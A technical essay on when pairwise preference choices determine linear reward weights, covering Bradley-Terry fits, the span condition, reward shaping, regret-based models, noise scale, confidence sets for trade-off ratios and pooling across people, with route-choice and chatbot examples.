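# Identifiability of Reward Weights Learned from Small Sets of Pairwise Preferences

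## Reward weights, pairwise comparisons and what it means to identify them

A reward function assigns a number to every option, and a planner or learning algorithm searches for the option with the highest number. Designers often define the function as a weighted sum of an option's measurable features. Choosing the features is usually easier than choosing the weights, since few people can state what a minute of their time is worth in dollars, or how much accuracy they would give up for a kinder reply from a chatbot. Designers therefore commonly show people two options at a time, record which one they pick, and infer the weights from these choices.

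Reward weights that differ several-fold can fit the same ten or hundred pairwise choices about equally well, but the fitting software will still return a single vector without indicating that others would have fit about as well. Identifiability is the question of when the choices determine the weights.

### The weighted sum

Let φ(option) be the list of an option's d features and w the vector of d reward weights. The reward is

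r(option) = w·φ(option) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Suppose a route planner uses two features, trip time in minutes and cost in dollars, and a driver's weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per dollar. A 30-minute route that costs $6 has a reward of −3 − 2.4 = −5.4. A 42-minute route that costs $2 has a reward of −4.2 − 0.8 = −5.0, so the driver prefers the slower route. Dividing the time weight by the cost weight gives the trade-off ratio, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which means this driver would pay up to 25 cents to save a minute, or $15 an hour. Transport economists estimate the same ratio for whole populations, most often with choice experiments, according to *Understanding valuation of travel time changes* (Ojeda-Cabral, Hess and Batley, 2016). The simplest such experiment varies only time and cost.

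An option can also be a long sequence of events, such as a robot's movement or several months of lockdown policy. Its features are then totals over all the steps. In the pandemic example in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), the summed features include the share of the population in critical condition and the severity of the restrictions.

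A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, so it reaches its maximum at the edge of the range of available features. It can favor an intermediate value only if the designer adds a feature that measures distance from that value. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) reports this problem with a robot that played a kind of mini-golf. The robot could reach a region of targets, but the best shot under a linear reward always lay near a corner of the region. After 15 questions per model, a more flexible reward model predicted users' choices significantly better than the linear one.

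### From a choice to a likelihood

When the driver compares the two routes, only the difference in reward matters, and that difference is w·φ(first) − w·φ(second) = w·x, where x is the difference vector: the features of the first option minus those of the second. For the fast route against the slow one, x = (−12, 4). A 60-minute route at $14 against a 72-minute route at $10 has the same x, so under this model it is the same question. A feature with equal values on both routes drops out altogether. A dataset of n comparisons therefore reduces to n difference vectors and n answers. (A driver who minds twelve extra minutes on a short trip but not on a long one breaks the model, and the designer would need another feature to capture this.)

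Next comes an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The noiseless model has the person always pick the option with the higher reward, so each answer reveals the sign of w·x and nothing else. The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistency:

P(first option chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x))

The probability is one half when w·x = 0, about 0.73 at 1, about 0.88 at 2 and about 0.98 at 4. Our driver has w·x = 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 and would take the fast route about 40% of the time. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) places the formula in a wider family of models, in which the person chooses by the sign of the reward difference plus a random error. Logistic errors give Bradley-Terry, and Gaussian errors give the older Thurstone-Mosteller model.

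The better assumption may depend on whether a human or a language model is answering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use Bradley-Terry to imitate human answers, although they consider its assumptions flawed, and suggest the noiseless model as a strong alternative for a language model's answers.

Under Bradley-Terry the fit is a familiar piece of statistics. Let yᵢ be 1 if the person chose the first option in comparison i and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the probability that the formula gives for weights w. The log-likelihood is

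ℓ(w) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

This is logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the difference vectors as its inputs and no intercept. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write the loss for training a reward model in this form. There is no intercept because swapping the two options turns x into −x and must turn p into 1 − p. An intercept would prevent this by adding a preference for whichever option came first on the screen. If ℓ has a finite maximum, the weights there satisfy Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ = 0, so each feature's differences have the same total whether they are weighted by the observed choices or by the predicted probabilities. In small datasets a finite maximum may not exist, because some weight vector may predict every answer correctly.

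### Two comparisons, worked through

Suppose a second driver wants more of both features, minutes saved and dollars saved relative to a default route. The weights are then non-negative. If we fix their sum at one, the weight on minutes is a and the weight on dollars is 1 − a, so only a is unknown. Fixing the sum doesn't affect which choices the noiseless model predicts, since multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no choice.

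The driver accepts a trade that saves 3 more minutes but 1 fewer dollar. This gives x = (3, −1), so 3a − (1 − a) > 0, which means a > 1/4. The driver then refuses a trade that saves 1 more minute but 2 fewer dollars. This gives x = (1, −2), so a − 2(1 − a) < 0, which means a < 2/3. The feasible set, meaning all the weights that agree with both answers, is the interval between 1/4 and 2/3. The trade-off ratio a/(1 − a) runs from 1/3 to 2 over that interval, so this driver values a minute at between 33 cents and $2, or an hour at between $20 and $120.

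With more features, the feasible set becomes a region with flat sides, one for each answer that still constrains it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find a point in this region by linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities, and note that the solution may not be unique. When it isn't, the result depends on the solver. The driver's answers don't favor a = 0.3 over a = 0.6, but a minute is worth 43 cents under the first and $1.50 under the second.

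Under Bradley-Terry, the same two answers rule out almost nothing, because the model allows people to sometimes choose against their own weights. With weights a and 1 − a used in the formula without rescaling, the likelihood of the two answers peaks near a = 0.49. It is still 52% of its peak value at a = 0, where minutes have no weight, and 56% at a = 1. The noiseless model excludes both extremes.

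### Not identified, or only weakly determined

Two different problems can produce a wide range of plausible weights. A weight is not identified if two different values of it would give the same probabilities for every choice the person could face. Suppose a third feature describes the weather, which is always the same for both routes. Its entry in x is always zero, so its weight never enters the likelihood, and no number of comparisons would provide any information about it.

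The driver's a, by contrast, is identified, because unlimited data would reveal it exactly. If the same driver answered the first question repeatedly, and Bradley-Terry held with these weights, the share of acceptances would settle at 1/(1 + exp(−(4a − 1))). A share of 73% would mean 4a − 1 = 1, so a = 1/2. Two answers determine a only weakly.

Scientists who fit mechanistic models make the same distinction between structural and practical identifiability. *Structural and practical identifiability of contrast transport models for DCE-MRI*, a paper on a medical imaging technique, explains that data quality makes no difference if the model's structure does not determine its parameters, and that a sound structure still needs suitable data. More answers to the same questions will make the estimate of a weakly determined weight more precise, but an unidentified weight requires different questions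 or an assumption from outside the data.

### Predicting, recovering, choosing

How much this matters depends on what the weights are for. The goal may be to predict the person's choices in new comparisons, to recover the weights themselves (for instance, to publish them or reuse them elsewhere), or to choose a good action with them.

Ge and colleagues use a simple example to show that predicting choices accurately doesn't require recovering the weights. In the example, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, choices are noiseless, and one option in every pair is better on every feature. The person always picks that option, so any permitted weight vector predicts the choices correctly, but no number of them can distinguish a person who cares only about the first feature from one who cares only about the second. For noiseless choices in general, they show that the number of comparisons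 needed for accurate prediction grows only in proportion to the number of features, provided that new pairs come from the same source as the old ones. No such guarantee exists for recovering the weights. The Bradley-Terry model changes the result because how often the person errs when one option is better on every feature gives information about the size of w·x, though this information is only as reliable as the model's assumption about errors.

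Choosing an action can require less information than recovering the weights. Suppose the second driver is choosing among routes that save 4 minutes and $3, 1 minute and $4, or 5 minutes and $1. The first route is best for every a between 1/4 and 2/3, so the planner can recommend it without narrowing a further. If a route that saves 5 minutes and $2 is added, the best choice depends on whether a exceeds 1/2, which the two answers do not determine.

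It can also be more demanding than prediction. Zhu and colleagues measure the error of the fitted weights ŵ by the quantity

√( (1/n) Σᵢ ((ŵ − w)·xᵢ)² )

which is the typical error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs in the dataset. Under Bradley-Terry, with bounded features and weights, it shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). Yet they also construct a problem with only four actions in which picking the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large n becomes. The average runs over the pairs that people compared, so the fit can be badly wrong about an action that those pairs hardly cover, and an overestimated action is the one that a search for the maximum will tend to return.

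*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers a user's reward weights from pairwise choices and uses them to blend specialized language models. The Bayesian estimates varied less from one sample of choices to another than the maximum-likelihood estimates did, but the maximum-likelihood weights often produced outputs that the simulated users liked better. Stable weights are useful for interpretation, but in this experiment they did not guarantee better outputs.

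### Where such weights are in use, and why the datasets are small

Some public bodies already use weighted sums to make decisions. In the United States, a patient's place in the queue for a donor lung depends on a weighted score. The *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) lists the weights. Expected survival on the waiting list, expected survival after the transplant and patient access each account for 25% of the points, biological difficulty of matching for 15%, and efficiency of placement for 10%. A proposal, parts of which already apply under emergency action, raises placement efficiency to 15% and shrinks the other four weights in proportion. This lowers the ratio of the waiting-list survival weight to the placement efficiency weight from 2.5 to about 1.6, but leaves the ratios among the four reduced weights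 unchanged.

The US transplant network consulted the transplant community about a planned kidney score. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, reports that 431 participants, 65% of them professionals at transplant hospitals, rated pairs of attributes on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9. They compared the attributes themselves, so the Bradley-Terry fit does not carry over directly. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) is closer to the method described here because its subjects chose between patient profiles. It uses the estimated weights only to break ties between plans that achieve the maximum number of transplants.

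In robotics, the options are movements and the features are quantities such as speed or distance from the edge of the road. In language-model training, the options are replies. Zhu and colleagues use the output of a pre-trained network with its last layer removed as the features, so the reward weights become a new last layer. Other projects use few features and fit separate weights for each user. *FaST* (2025) does this with a short questionnaire in which the user picks one of several replies, using a likelihood that extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options.

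Data are scarce in most of these settings because the answers come from people, and a yes-or-no choice carries at most one bit of information. Bıyık contrasts this with a demonstration, in which the person reveals an action at every time step. Simulated answers are easy to generate, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could use one or two thousand of them per task. A real user who wants a personalized assistant will not answer that many questions. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) adapts its reward model to a new user with a few dozen ranked pairs.

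Whether a set of comparisons is small depends on the number of reward features, d, as well as the number of comparisons, n. Shen and colleagues test their method with as few as 10 comparisons, and their radiology task has 29 reward features. Ten difference vectors can span at most ten of the 29 directions in weight space. The likelihood is flat along the remaining 19 or more, so the estimate there depends on the method's starting assumptions.

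## What even unlimited comparisons leave undetermined

Removing the flat directions in the radiology task would take at least 19 more comparisons, and each new difference vector would have to be linearly independent of the earlier ones. Changes to the reward that leave w·x the same for every pair are also flat directions, and no number of comparisons can remove them.

### Constants and fixed features

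Adding the same number c to the reward of every option doesn't change the difference between any two options, since (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. The choices therefore show which option is better, but not whether either is good. For example, a driver who would happily take either route and a driver who would rather stay at home can give identical answers.

The constant can also change from one situation to the next, as long as both options in a pair share it. People who rate chatbots usually compare two replies to the same prompt, so a term that depends only on the prompt cancels too. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the reward's zero level as arbitrary for each prompt. A reply to one prompt with a fitted reward of 3 may be worse than a reply to another prompt with a fitted reward of 1.

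In a weighted sum, a feature that never differs within a pair, like the weather in the earlier route example, produces a term of this kind, and its weight can take any value. Multiplying that feature by one that does vary gives a new feature whose weight the comparisons can help determine. If a driver compares a 30-minute route with a 42-minute one, both in the rain, "minutes in the rain" differs by 12. The driver's answers can then show that they mind delay more in the rain, but not how much they mind the rain itself.

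Labels on single replies can fix the constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) fits an average reward and a spread for each reply, and proves that comparisons alone leave a shift and a common rescaling undetermined. It then adds labels on single replies. The probabilities that a reply's reward exceeds each of two thresholds are enough to determine the average and the spread.

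### The span condition

Unlimited comparisons determine w if and only if their difference vectors span all d dimensions. Constants and fixed features are special cases of this rule. Suppose w and w′ give the same probability for every pair. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so (w − w′)·x = 0 for every difference vector x. If the difference vectors span all d dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so w = w′. If they do not, some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to all of them, and w + cv fits exactly as well as w for every real number c.

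Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, prove that spanning is both necessary and sufficient. Their model is broader than Bradley-Terry: people may consider only the features that stand out in a given pair, and the model sets the other entries of x to zero. When people consider every feature, it reduces to Bradley-Terry with a weighted sum. They also give an equivalent test. Average the matrix xxᵀ over all the pairs; the weights are identified exactly when its smallest eigenvalue is above zero. (If the eigenvalue is positive but tiny, the weights are identified but may be weakly determined.)

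The condition limits how many weights a small pool of options can identify. Every difference φᵢ − φₖ equals (φᵢ − φ₁) − (φₖ − φ₁), so m options yield at most m − 1 independent difference vectors, however many pairs a designer forms from them. Ten sample replies make 45 pairs but at most 9 independent differences, which are too few to identify 12 weights.

A large pool of pairs can also fail to identify the weights. Suppose the first driver's weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per dollar, and every pair offers three minutes saved for each extra dollar. Then x = (−3k, k) for various k, and w·x = k(−3w₁ + w₂) = −0.1k. Any weights with w₂ = 3w₁ − 0.1 give the same probabilities. These include (0, −0.1), under which time is worthless, and (−1, −3.1), under which a minute is worth 32 cents. If we assume the driver dislikes paying, unlimited answers establish only that a minute is worth less than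 a third of a dollar. Adding a single question at another rate, such as ten minutes for a dollar, makes the differences x span both dimensions, so the answers can determine both weights.

### Category probabilities that sum to one

New questions do not help when the dependence holds for every possible option. Suppose a classifier outputs the probabilities that a chatbot reply is judgmental, supportive, neutral, humorous or evasive. These five probabilities always sum to one, so the entries of the difference vector x between any two replies sum to zero. Equivalently, v·x = 0 for v = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The difference vectors therefore span at most four dimensions, and adding the same constant c to all five weights changes no choice probability.

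These three weight vectors are indistinguishable:

| Judgmental | Supportive | Neutral | Humorous | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| −4 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |

A reader of the top row would conclude that users punish judgmental replies and like supportive ones, but the middle row appears to show that users don't mind judgmental replies. The trade-off ratio between supportive and humorous is 2 in the top row, about 1.14 in the middle row and 0 in the bottom row. Yet in all three rows, shifting 0.2 of probability from judgmental to supportive raises the reward by 0.8.

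The comparisons identify only the differences between the weights. In general, data determine a combination a·w if and only if a lies in the span of the difference vectors. If the replies vary enough for these vectors to span four dimensions, the condition here is that the entries of a sum to zero. To report individual weights, an analyst needs a convention, such as setting one category's weight to zero. The judgmental weight is then −3 if the neutral weight is set to zero and −4 if the supportive weight is.

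The ambiguity does not affect the choice of a single reply, because c raises the reward of every reply equally. It can matter when rewards are summed over a conversation. A ten-reply conversation gains 10c and a three-reply conversation gains only 3c, so a large enough c makes the longer conversation score higher, whatever the replies contain.

### Rewards summed over time

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out such ambiguities for many kinds of data. In their setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each step earns a reward R(s, a, s′) that depends on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A trajectory is a sequence of steps, and its return is the discounted sum Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). A policy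 is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected return.

A data source can be treated as a function f that takes a reward function and gives the data it would generate in unlimited supply. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no algorithm can use those data to distinguish R₁ from R₂. A use of the reward can be treated as another function g, such as one that gives the best policies under a reward. The data suffice for that use, even if they don't identify the reward, when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

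Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ assigns a number to every state and is zero where the task ends. In the discounted return of an n-step trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). For a complete trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is the same at every starting state, the returns of all complete trajectories change by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the change. The expected returns of all policies also shift equally, so the best policy does not change.

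When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is the span condition again. Suppose one feature measures how many meters closer to its dock a robot gets at each step. Without discounting, the feature's total over a movement is the starting distance minus the final distance. If both movements in every pair start at the same spot and finish at the dock, their totals are equal, so the comparisons don't constrain this feature's weight.

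The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues. The last column assumes that the agent will act in the same environment that produced the data.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Can they change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry choices between sequences of any length, including an empty one | Rewards for impossible steps | No |
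| Bradley-Terry choices between complete trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; rewards for steps the agent can never reach | No, in the states it can reach |
| Noiseless choices between sequences of any length | Multiplication by a positive number; rewards for impossible steps; in some tasks, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Yes, in some tasks |
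| The policy of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often | Any potential shaping; moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average | No |
| The policy of an agent that uses every best action and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions best | No |

The result in the top row depends on including the empty sequence, whose return is zero. When the alternative is the empty sequence, the log-odds of choosing a single step equal that step's reward multiplied by a noise parameter, which the theorem takes as known. But in practice, raters seldom get to choose between an event and nothing. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy choices over noiseless ones also depends on the exact form of the noise.

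Comparisons can distinguish some rewards that demonstrations cannot. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for heads and 0 for tails average 2, and so do rewards of 0 and 4, so an agent would behave identically under either. If the odds of heads later rise to 90%, the averages become 3.6 and 0.4. A person's preference between a trajectory that ended in heads and one that ended in tails would distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can imply any value for an action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Econometricians face a similar limit when they study observed behavior. In the standard model that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the log-ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their long-run values, so the behavior identifies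 only differences.

Adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the best policy in a discounted task that never ends, because it is equivalent to shaping with a constant Φ. If the task can end, Φ must be zero at the end states, so adding a constant to every step before the end is no longer shaping and may change the best policy.

### Summed reward and regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for segments, which are short stretches of behavior of equal length. It defines a preference model as identifiable if unlimited choices between segments recover the set of best policies, even if they do not recover the reward itself. The usual model, in which people compare the summed rewards of two segments, is not always identifiable in this sense.

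One of their proofs uses a gamble. A safe action earns 0, and a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. In noiseless comparisons, people prefer the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, for any positive prize. These comparisons therefore can't distinguish a prize of 11, which makes the gamble worth 0.5 on average and the best action, from a prize of 9, which makes it worth −0.5 and the safe action best. Bradley-Terry noise makes the prize identifiable in principle, but hardly in practice, because people would pick the safe outcome over the prize only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and about once in 8,100 if it is 9.

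A second proof involves no chance events. Suppose an agent can finish a task either in one step with a penalty of 3 or in two steps with equal, smaller penalties. The two-step route is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 1 and worse if each has a penalty of 2. In both cases, people comparing single steps prefer the one with the smaller penalty, so even noiseless answers do not reveal which route is better.

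When the segments in each pair have equal length, even noisy choices can't reveal a constant c added to the reward of every step. This matters when the length of the task can vary. Take a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Both segments in a pair gain the same total, so every choice probability stays the same. If the number of steps is a feature, it never differs within a pair, so the comparisons don't constrain its weight. Knox and colleagues report that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically in such tasks, with both simulated and human preferences, unless they applied a stopgap. The remedy is to add zero-reward steps to segments that finish early. If one segment has three real steps and another has one real step and two padded ones, adding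 c to each real step changes the difference between their totals by 2c, so c no longer cancels.

If each segment is a single step, as in much language-model training, the choices also carry no information about the discount factor, because discounting affects only steps after the first. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the discount factor is known.

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead. Where actions have certain outcomes, a segment's regret is

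V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V(s) is the best total reward obtainable from state s onward. In the grid, two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a summed reward of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4. Where outcomes are uncertain, the definition uses expected values, so good or bad luck does not count. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is a best action. People who compare regret therefore favor zero-regret segments over all others, with or without noise, and the top-ranked segments reveal the best actions in every state. This proves that regret-based choices identify the set of best policies.

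The proof requires that the data include every possible pair of segments and that people can recognize the best course of action, which is doubtful when they lack expertise. In a delivery game, however, the regret model predicted human raters' preferences better than summed reward did.

Many systems still fit summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people actually compare regret, such a fit learns the optimal advantage function, which gives each action's shortfall from the best available action. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so an agent that treats the true advantages as rewards still acts optimally. However, the estimated advantage of the best action may not be zero. If some loop back to the same state then has a positive total, the agent can circle forever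 instead of finishing. In 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, using the estimates as rewards gave a different result from taking the action with the highest estimate. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75. A designer who read the fitted values as rewards would also misinterpret them, since they already include the consequences of later actions.

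### When choices do not follow Bradley-Terry

Everything so far assumes that some weight vector reproduces the choice probabilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the fit approaches when none does. For one pair, let p be the true probability that people choose the first option and p̂ the model's probability. The expected loss is

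−p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p̂)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the choice itself, which no weights can reduce. KL(p ‖ p̂), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two probabilities and is zero only when they agree. With unlimited data, the fit therefore minimizes

Σ q(pair) · KL(p ‖ p̂)

where q is the share of comparisons that involve each pair. If some weights make every mismatch zero, the shares don't matter, provided the pairs satisfy the span condition. Otherwise the fit accepts errors on rare pairs to reduce errors on common ones, and changing q changes the answer.

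Bradley-Terry implies that the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero, because (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. Real choices can violate this. Bower and Balzano cite an experiment on the compactness of electoral districts, in which people chose district A over B 100% of the time and B over C 67% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. On any single scale, A's lead over C should be at least as large as its lead over B, because people preferred B to C. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested 15,001 votes between language models on the comparison site Chatbot Arena and rejected all single-score models (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and may come partly from pooling different voters and prompts.

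When a model doesn't match how people choose, its fitted rewards can reverse the ranking of two options. In an example from Xing, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but people notice some differences more easily than others. In one case, they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, so the majority is right about every pair. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards relative to C are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, which puts B first. If they compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fitted rewards are about 1.09 for A and 1.00 for B, which puts A first.

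More comparisons bring the fit closer to this target, but they don't make the target correct. Pukdee and colleagues simulated one set of choices that followed Bradley-Terry and one that did not, with the same target for both. With 131,072 comparisons, both fits came close to that target, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry held and 6.6 when it did not.

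The same dependence on q arises when people follow Bradley-Terry but the fitted family of rewards is too narrow. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves this for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. Depending on how many times each pair is compared, the trained model can reverse a preference or have a lower average reward than before training.

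A missing feature has the same effect on a weighted sum. Suppose a driver's time weight is −0.1 per minute on short trips and −0.04 on long ones, but the model allows only one time weight. Suppose also that the two options in each pair differ only by ten minutes of travel time. The fitted weight converges to about −0.093 if 90% of the pairs are short trips, and to about −0.046 if 90% are long trips. With a cost weight of −0.4 per dollar, two analysts with unlimited answers from the same driver would estimate the value of a minute at 23 cents from the first mix of trips and 11 cents from the second.

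## How choice noise and differences between people enter the weights

Those two analysts disagreed because their questions covered different trips. Two analysts who ask identical questions can also report different weights if one group of respondents chooses less consistently than the other, or if each set of answers comes from people with different preferences.

### Weights divided by noise

Economists and psychologists derive the Bradley-Terry formula from the random utility model, in which an option's utility is

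u = w·φ + s·ε

The random term ε stands for whatever the features leave out, such as a passing mood or a misread price, and the noise scale s sets its size. The person picks the option with the higher utility. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a Gaussian version in 1927. Duncan Luce derived logistic choice in 1959 from the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on which others are available, and Daniel McFadden developed the model in econometrics. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, note that the logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to any number of options, is the only random utility model that satisfies Luce's assumption.

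The person chooses the first option when w·x + s(ε₁ − ε₂) is positive. If the two random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, their difference follows the logistic distribution, so

P(first option chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w/s)·x))

The weights w and the noise scale s appear in the formula only as the ratio w/s. Doubling both leaves every probability unchanged, so no choice data can separate them. The Bradley-Terry formula sets s = 1 by convention. Thurstone's model usually sets the variance of the Gaussian difference to one instead, so its weights are roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times smaller when fitted to the same choices.

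Suppose one survey of drivers gives weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per dollar, and a second gives −0.05 and −0.2. The second group may care half as much about both features, or it may have the same underlying weights as the first and twice the noise, perhaps because its members answered on their phones while walking. Both explanations predict the same choices. The trade-off is 25 cents a minute in both surveys because s cancels in the ratio of the weights.

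A third survey that gives −0.1 and −0.2 does show a difference in taste, since its ratio is 50 cents. But it doesn't show whether these drivers mind delay more than the first group does or mind paying less. If their choices were half as noisy, the same fit would mean weights of −0.05 and −0.1, both closer to zero than the first group's.

### Testing for a difference in taste

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, proposed a test for whether two datasets differ in taste or only in noise. The analyst first fits each dataset separately, using 2d weights in total, and adds the two maximized log-likelihoods to get L_separate. The analyst then fits both datasets together, requiring the second weight vector to be a multiple λ of the first, which leaves d weights and λ to estimate. This can be done with ordinary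 logistic regression. For each of several trial values of λ, the analyst multiplies the second dataset's difference vectors by λ, pools the data, and fits the model, then keeps the λ with the highest log-likelihood, L_λ.

If the groups differ only in noise, 2(L_separate − L_λ) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. A large value is evidence that tastes differ, and λ then has no clear interpretation. If the value is not large, the analyst can test for a difference in noise by fixing λ at 1, refitting, and comparing twice the drop in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

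When time and cost are the only features, the taste test has one degree of freedom and amounts to checking whether the two groups have the same trade-off ratio. In small datasets the test will often miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the groups have the same tastes.

### Intervals for a trade-off ratio

Trade-off ratios can be compared between groups, but they can be very imprecise because the weight in the denominator may be close to zero, which could make the ratio enormous.

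Let a and b be the fitted time and cost weights, with variances v_a and v_b and covariance c, and let R = a/b. The delta method treats the ratio as locally linear in the two weights, which gives the approximate variance

Var(R) ≈ (v_a − 2Rc + R²v_b)/b²

The 95% interval is R plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it is always finite and symmetric.

Fieller's method tests each candidate ratio ρ separately. If ρ is the true ratio, then a − ρb should be close to zero, so the method keeps every ρ for which

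(a − ρb)² ≤ 1.96² · (v_a − 2ρc + ρ²v_b)

The table shows the results of both methods for a = −0.1 and b = −0.4, assuming uncorrelated errors. The estimated ratio is 25 cents a minute in every row.

| Standard error of time weight | Standard error of cost weight | Delta interval | Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 9 to 41 cents | 13 to 53 cents |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | −7 to 57 cents | Above 10 cents, or below −$1.10 |
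| 0.10 | 0.25 | −33 to 83 cents | Every value |

In the middle row, the cost weight is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The implied value of a minute is very large if the true weight is just below zero, and very negative if it is just above. An analyst who assumes that drivers dislike paying can discard the negative values, but can then conclude only that a minute is worth at least 10 cents. The delta interval wrongly excludes everything above 57 cents.

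According to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), a Fieller set is always an interval, two disjoint unbounded pieces or the whole real line, and it is bounded exactly when the denominator differs significantly from zero. A better formula would not remove the problem, because no informative interval can be valid in finite samples if the denominator may be arbitrarily close to zero. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) cites a proof of this.

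Inverting the ratio can make the result easier to report. In the middle row, the time weight is five standard errors from zero, so the same Fieller set expressed in minutes per dollar is a bounded interval from −0.9 to 10.4.

The choice of method matters less when the denominator is well determined. Hole (2007), in *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay*, simulated choice data and found that the delta, Fieller, bootstrap and Krinsky-Robb methods were reasonably accurate and gave similar results in most scenarios. The Krinsky-Robb method draws many weight vectors from the estimated distribution and computes the ratio for each. The delta method was the most accurate on well-conditioned data, and the bootstrap performed better with noisy data and a misspecified model. Percentiles are a better summary of simulated ratios than the mean, because a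 ratio of two normally distributed estimates has no finite mean, as Lye points out in recommending Fieller's method over the delta method.

### One weight vector for many people

Most datasets pool answers from several people. Suppose four people compare two replies. Three prefer reply A by a reward difference of 1, and the fourth prefers reply B by 4, so B is better by 0.25 on average. Under Bradley-Terry, each of the three picks A 73% of the time and the fourth picks it 2% of the time. A therefore wins 55% of the comparisons, and a pooled fit puts it ahead by 0.21. The fourth person already picks B almost every time, so a stronger preference for B could hardly change the result.

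(Even the average depends on a convention. Each person's rewards are in units of that person's own noise, so someone who chooses more consistently counts for more.)

If the fit has a separate reward for every option and people compare all pairs equally often, it ranks the options by Borda count, the share of comparisons that an option wins against randomly chosen alternatives. This is because maximizing the likelihood makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization also ranks options by Borda count, and proves that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward.

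Pooling can distort trade-off ratios as well. Suppose every driver has a time weight of −0.1, but half have a cost weight of −0.1 and half have −0.7. The average weights are −0.1 and −0.4, which imply that a minute is worth 25 cents. The average of the drivers' own ratios is 57 cents, since half would pay $1 to save a minute and the others 14 cents. If a survey varies one feature at a time, the pooled fit with unlimited data gives 26 cents a minute when the price gap is always $1 and 37 cents when it is always $5. The estimate is higher at $5 because the cost-sensitive drivers already pick the cheaper route 97% of the time and can't become much more consistent.

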